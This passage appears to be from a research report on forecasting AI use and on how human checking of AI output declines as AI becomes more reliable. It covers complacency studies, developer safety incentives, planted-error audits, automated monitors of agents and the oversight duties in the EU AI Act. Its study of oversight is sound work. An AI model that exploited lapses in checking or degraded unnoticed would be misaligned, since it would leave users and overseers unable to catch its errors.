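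The panel also forecasts how good AI will become. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human would need. The measure started at 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 3.5 and the public 3. The median date for reaching eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

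The forecasts for the end of 2026 look too low. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the roughly eight months between the survey and the end of the year means doubling about every seven months. In November, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would grow to about 7 by the end of the year. The comparison is rough because METR's figure is for 50% success on a partly different set of tasks.

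How much such an error matters for adoption is disputed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. In the 100-person example, this is true of the doubtful group, which hardly responds when the AI improves by 24 points in two years, but not of the cautious group, which goes from giving AI 27% of its tasks to 93%.

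The example leaves out organisations, which can delay use even when everyone is convinced. If an employer took a year to approve the improving AI and its staff couldn't try it in the meantime, they would start learning a year late. Their expectations would also be a year out of date, unless they had used AI elsewhere.

Few forecasts of AI use have reached their target dates, so there is little evidence of how accurate they are. The businesses in the Census Bureau's survey expected AI use to grow slightly faster than it did. The panel's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 can't be checked yet. Forecasters who are accurate over a few months also might not be accurate over several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, on its existential risk forecasting tournament, lists the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy as a question that later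 results will help answer.

### Which inputs are known

Current use is the best-measured input. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in her occupation and asked which she did and which she used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. The share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six, and it did not exceed 70% for any single task.

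People who do very similar work differ a lot in how much they use AI. A forecast based only on what AI can do would miss this. Published scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in use between occupations, depending on the score.

Records from AI companies are a weaker guide to who uses AI for what. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data are classified as editing documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. Bick and colleagues explain that the software sorting the conversations usually has no information about the user's job, so it may label a lawyer's draft as editing. The records also omit people who don't use AI.

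Bick and colleagues also found signs that experience with AI in one area leads people to use it in others. Experienced users used AI for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs included tasks for which AI was popular were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Some of this pattern may arise because enthusiastic people use AI more in every area. But factors that raised AI use at work, and probably had little to do with personal enthusiasm, were also associated with more use outside work. If experience in one area does lead to use in others, the plateau in the example may end sooner than the table suggests.

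The other inputs are closer to guesses. Estimates of how fast pessimistic ChatGPT users learned vary widely. Benchmarks track AI's progress on test questions, but a forecaster needs its accuracy on people's own tasks. Evidence linking belief to use comes mostly from short experiments and one study of ChatGPT's first six months. Hardly anyone has measured how well users still work without AI.

Some of these guesses affect the forecast far more than others. With the good AI in the example, forecast use reaches 62% after two years. Halving the hopeful group's learning speed changes the forecast by less than one percentage point, because its members use AI so much that they learn quickly anyway. But if the doubtful group starts by expecting 65% accuracy instead of 55%, the forecast rises to 86%.

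A forecaster with a small budget should start by asking people who rarely use AI how often they think it would do their own tasks correctly. Surveys rarely include this question, and forecasters can't get the answer from users' records.

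## What learning does to human oversight

As people learn about AI, they change how closely they check its work, and forecasts of how much they will use it leave this out. Someone who finds that an assistant is usually right has less reason to check it, and so can miss more of its mistakes even if their belief about it is accurate.

### When checking pays

A user who wants to save time should check an answer if

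believed error rate × loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose a user takes 2 minutes to check an answer and loses 60 minutes to each error she misses. She will expect checking to save time only if she believes the assistant is wrong more than 3.3% of the time (2/60). If she knows it is wrong 5% of the time, she checks every answer and, if her checks are perfect, catches every error. If the vendor then cuts the error rate to 2% and she learns this, she stops checking. In 1,000 answers, the assistant now makes 20 errors instead of 50, but she misses all 20.

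The user is right to stop checking if she bears the whole loss, because she loses 1,200 minutes to 20 errors and checking all 1,000 answers would take 2,000. But if each error also takes 240 minutes of a customer's time, the two of them lose 6,000 minutes in total. Checking would then save them time overall whenever the error rate is above 0.67%, even though she stops checking once it falls below 3.3%.

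People can also check less thoroughly instead of stopping altogether. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who is more likely to find an error the longer she looks. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to fix, but costs 600 minutes if she misses it. If the AI's error rate is q, her best checking time in minutes is

5 × ln(q / 0.85%)

and she shouldn't check at all if q is below 0.85%. She checks for about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of her finished work contains an error. A better AI makes her faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough not to check.

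The jump from no uncaught errors to 2% in the first example therefore depends on checks being all or nothing. Lijo's only experiment used an AI reviewer, which did switch abruptly between checking and not checking, but this is weak evidence of how people behave.

In Lijo's model, a worker loses more by overestimating the AI's reliability than by underestimating it. If she believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value, she saves about 12 minutes per task, but the extra errors leave her 33.5 minutes worse off overall. She loses only 7 minutes if she believes the error rate is ten times its true value.

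### Losing the evidence

Overconfident users usually learn from the mistakes they see, but a user who has stopped checking the assistant's answers keeps using it without seeing its mistakes. If an update raises its error rate from 2% to 10%, she loses an average of 6 minutes per answer to errors, and a 2-minute check becomes worthwhile again. But she won't know this until the errors affect her, and she may never find out if they affect a customer instead.

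She also needs a lot of evidence before she can safely stop checking. Lijo gives a formula for how many checks in a row must find no errors before she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below her threshold. The number is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, which is 89 checks for a threshold of 3.3% and 352 for 0.85%. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time has only a 17% chance of getting 89 answers right in a row, so a user with a 3.3% threshold will usually have to check for longer, even though she would be right to stop.

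### Automation complacency

Researchers described a similar problem in aviation and industry long before chatbots. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* pointed out in 1983 that reliable automation leaves people to make rare but difficult interventions with little practice. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the word "misuse" for relying on automation too much, and Lee and See later explained how trust can lead to it. Parasuraman and Manzey then found complacency in experts as well as novices, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that training does little to prevent it.

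Complacency is partly a failure of attention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises research showing that people pay less attention to whatever a machine is handling for them. A complacent person may spend two minutes on a check without paying full attention, and still believe that she has checked. If errors had worse consequences, someone who had decided the check wasn't worth the time should start checking again, but the complacent person might not check any better.

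Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. Some said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible test, and sometimes it contained a defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the failed tests but often missed the hidden defects, even when they were very confident. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, so the number of checks someone makes is a poor measure of oversight.

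Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approving a coding agent's actions missed most of the dangerous ones and did worse as sessions grew longer. This adds to the doubt that experienced users gave up much protection when they began approving fewer steps individually.

### Who keeps developers honest

Checking also gives developers a reason to make their products safe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model in which users and developers interact repeatedly and tend to copy whoever is doing best. In the paper, "trust" means the behaviour of checking less often.

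Some users in the model always use the AI, some never do, and some check it every round and leave if it is unsafe. Others check every round until the AI has been safe three times in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds, this roughly halves how often they check. A fifth type stops trusting the AI after three unsafe rounds and then checks only occasionally whether it has improved.

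In the model's standard settings, a developer earns 4 units per round from each user and pays 0.5 to make its AI safe. If the penalty for an unsafe AI is 0.1 and nobody checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from each user and a safe one earns 3.5. A user who checks leaves after the first unsafe round, so an unsafe developer earns an average of 0.39 per round from that user. These figures imply that a developer earns more by being safe if more than about 11% of users check and the rest always use the AI.

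Once developers are safe, each user does better by leaving the checking to others. In the simulations with this weak penalty, developers stayed safe when checking was cheap. At a medium cost, safety rose and fell in cycles as users relaxed and became careful again. When checking was expensive, most users stopped checking, developers stopped paying for safety, and users then abandoned AI.

Bashir and colleagues find three possible long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that most people use, and safe AI that most people use. Most people can end up using unsafe AI if it is still somewhat useful and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety. They conclude that safe, widely used AI requires affordable checking and meaningful penalties.

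In the formulas, a penalty of 1 unit makes safety more profitable for developers even if nobody checks, because an unsafe developer then earns only 3. But the penalty in the model is automatic, whereas a real regulator first has to find out that a product is unsafe.

Bashir and colleagues didn't fit the model to data. The model also assumes that a developer stays either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, so it leaves out products that get worse after users stop checking. It may therefore understate the danger of checking less.

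### A market with good and bad AI

Published accuracy figures could tell people which systems to use and when to check them. Economists call bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones "lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave in a market where some AI systems are lemons.

In one experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They immediately learned whether the answer was right, and earned 30 coins (about 10 US cents) if it was.

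Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad, but participants didn't know how many. They got ten new systems after each decision, so they couldn't find a good one and stick with it.

Three groups of 50 people saw only the systems' names. Three more groups of 50 also saw an accuracy label, which was "high" for all the good systems and a third of the bad ones, so only a low label was conclusive. The last group, of 30, had nine bad systems and saw labels for both accuracy and data quality, which together identified the one good system.

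| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a random system | Accuracy of a random system with a high label | Decisions delegated, with or without accuracy labels | Gain from accuracy labels, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 coins |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Someone with that accuracy should always delegate when three systems are bad, never when nine are, and only with labels when six are. Participants adjusted in the right direction but much too little. Their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over the 30 decisions, even though they saw every result.

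Accuracy labels helped people choose better systems but didn't significantly change how often they delegated. Without labels, people facing six bad systems earned 39 fewer coins per ten decisions than those facing three. Adding labels recovered 25 of those coins. With nine bad systems, labels raised earnings by 8 coins, which could be due to chance.

Compared with no labels, full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions, or about three extra right answers. Yet this group delegated only 58% of decisions, although they could always choose a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment, or about five right answers. Some may have overrated their own ability or preferred to decide for themselves.

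The market was artificial in that the bad systems did worse than a coin toss, every label was honest, and sellers couldn't change their prices or products. Participants also couldn't check an AI's answer before accepting it, so although the experiment shows that even incomplete labels can help people choose an AI, it doesn't show whether labels help them supervise it.

### What different remedies can reveal

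Users need accuracy figures for each type of task to supervise an AI well. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 0.5% of emails and 8% of contracts, and a user's work is 80% emails and 20% contracts. The average error rate is 2%. If she checks only when the error rate is above 3.3%, and she knows only the average, she will stop checking both. If she knows both figures, she will keep checking the contracts. But the figures can go out of date when the vendor changes the model, and they don't measure how many errors she catches.

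An employer can measure how well people catch errors by planting some in the work they review. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, she probably catches between about 69% and 91% of errors of that kind. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar test of AI reviewers, with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. According to the paper, the method measures missed errors but not false alarms. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

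An employer can also make checking worthwhile again by planting errors. If 2% of answers contain real errors and the employer plants errors in another 3%, about 5% are wrong, which is above the 3.3% threshold. This works only if missing a planted error matters to the reviewer as much as missing a real one.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such tests for companies that use AI agents in their own research. At these companies, automated monitors do most of the reviewing, and less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. According to the paper, nobody has yet published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

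Random audits show whether the AI itself is getting worse. Suppose a team gets 1,000 answers a month from an AI, checks a random 50, and investigates if it finds four or more errors. Checking 50 answers takes 100 minutes, while checking all of them would take 2,000. If the error rate stays at 2%, the team will have a false alarm in about one month out of 50. If the rate rises to 10%, the team has a 75% chance of noticing within a month and a 94% chance within two. If it rises only to 4%, the chance of noticing is just 14% each month.

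The sample has to be random, because people who check only suspicious answers learn little about errors that look convincing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies also record who reviewed each output, how, and when anyone found a defect. An audit of agents may need to include their actions, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors.

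Incident reports reveal rare failures better than one user's experience does. If an AI makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, someone who gives it 1,000 tasks a year will see one about every ten years. A shared database covering 500 such users could record 50 a year. But it would miss errors that nobody noticed, and its count could rise just because people used AI more, as the count of invented citations could.

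Of these remedies, random audits are most like the immediate feedback that helped students recognise a bad adviser, provided the people who rely on the AI see the results.

### When the AI is better than the checker

Checking can waste time and make the results worse. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly changes 3% of its right answers. In 1,000 answers, she removes 10 errors and adds about 29, so the total rises from 20 to about 39. As AI improves, more reviewers will add more errors than they remove, and employers could reasonably ask them to do something else.

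This is a good argument against letting such a reviewer overrule the AI on every answer. It is a weaker argument against random audits, which measure the AI's performance without changing its answers. An auditor can also compare the answers with later outcomes or ask several experts. Without such checks, nobody can know whether the AI is still better than the reviewer after the vendor changes it.

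Faster checks would also help. If an AI gave sources or test results that cut a check from 2 minutes to 30 seconds, the threshold in the first example would fall from 3.3% to 0.8%. An AI that was wrong 2% of the time would then be worth checking, as long as the reviewer could judge the evidence. But if the AI is better than every available expert and nobody ever learns the right answer, even an audit may reveal little.

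### What the EU's AI Act asks

The current text of *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance on high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and policing. Providers must supply these systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware that they may accept answers automatically or trust them too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop the system.

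These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

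The European Commission's *Article 26* says that organisations using high-risk systems will also have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep any of its logs they control for at least six months.

Knowing about automation bias may not change how people oversee AI much. A user who knows about it still saves time by not checking an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, and warnings may not prevent lapses of attention. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context of its use cause over-reliance. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* adds that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more, and that Article 14 of the Act doesn't deal with this.

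For some systems that identify people by their physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control. If each person misses 20% of false matches independently, both will miss only 4%. But if both have become less careful because the system is usually right, they may miss the same ones.

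Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. An organisation could do this itself by planting errors, and could run random audits using the logs it has to keep.
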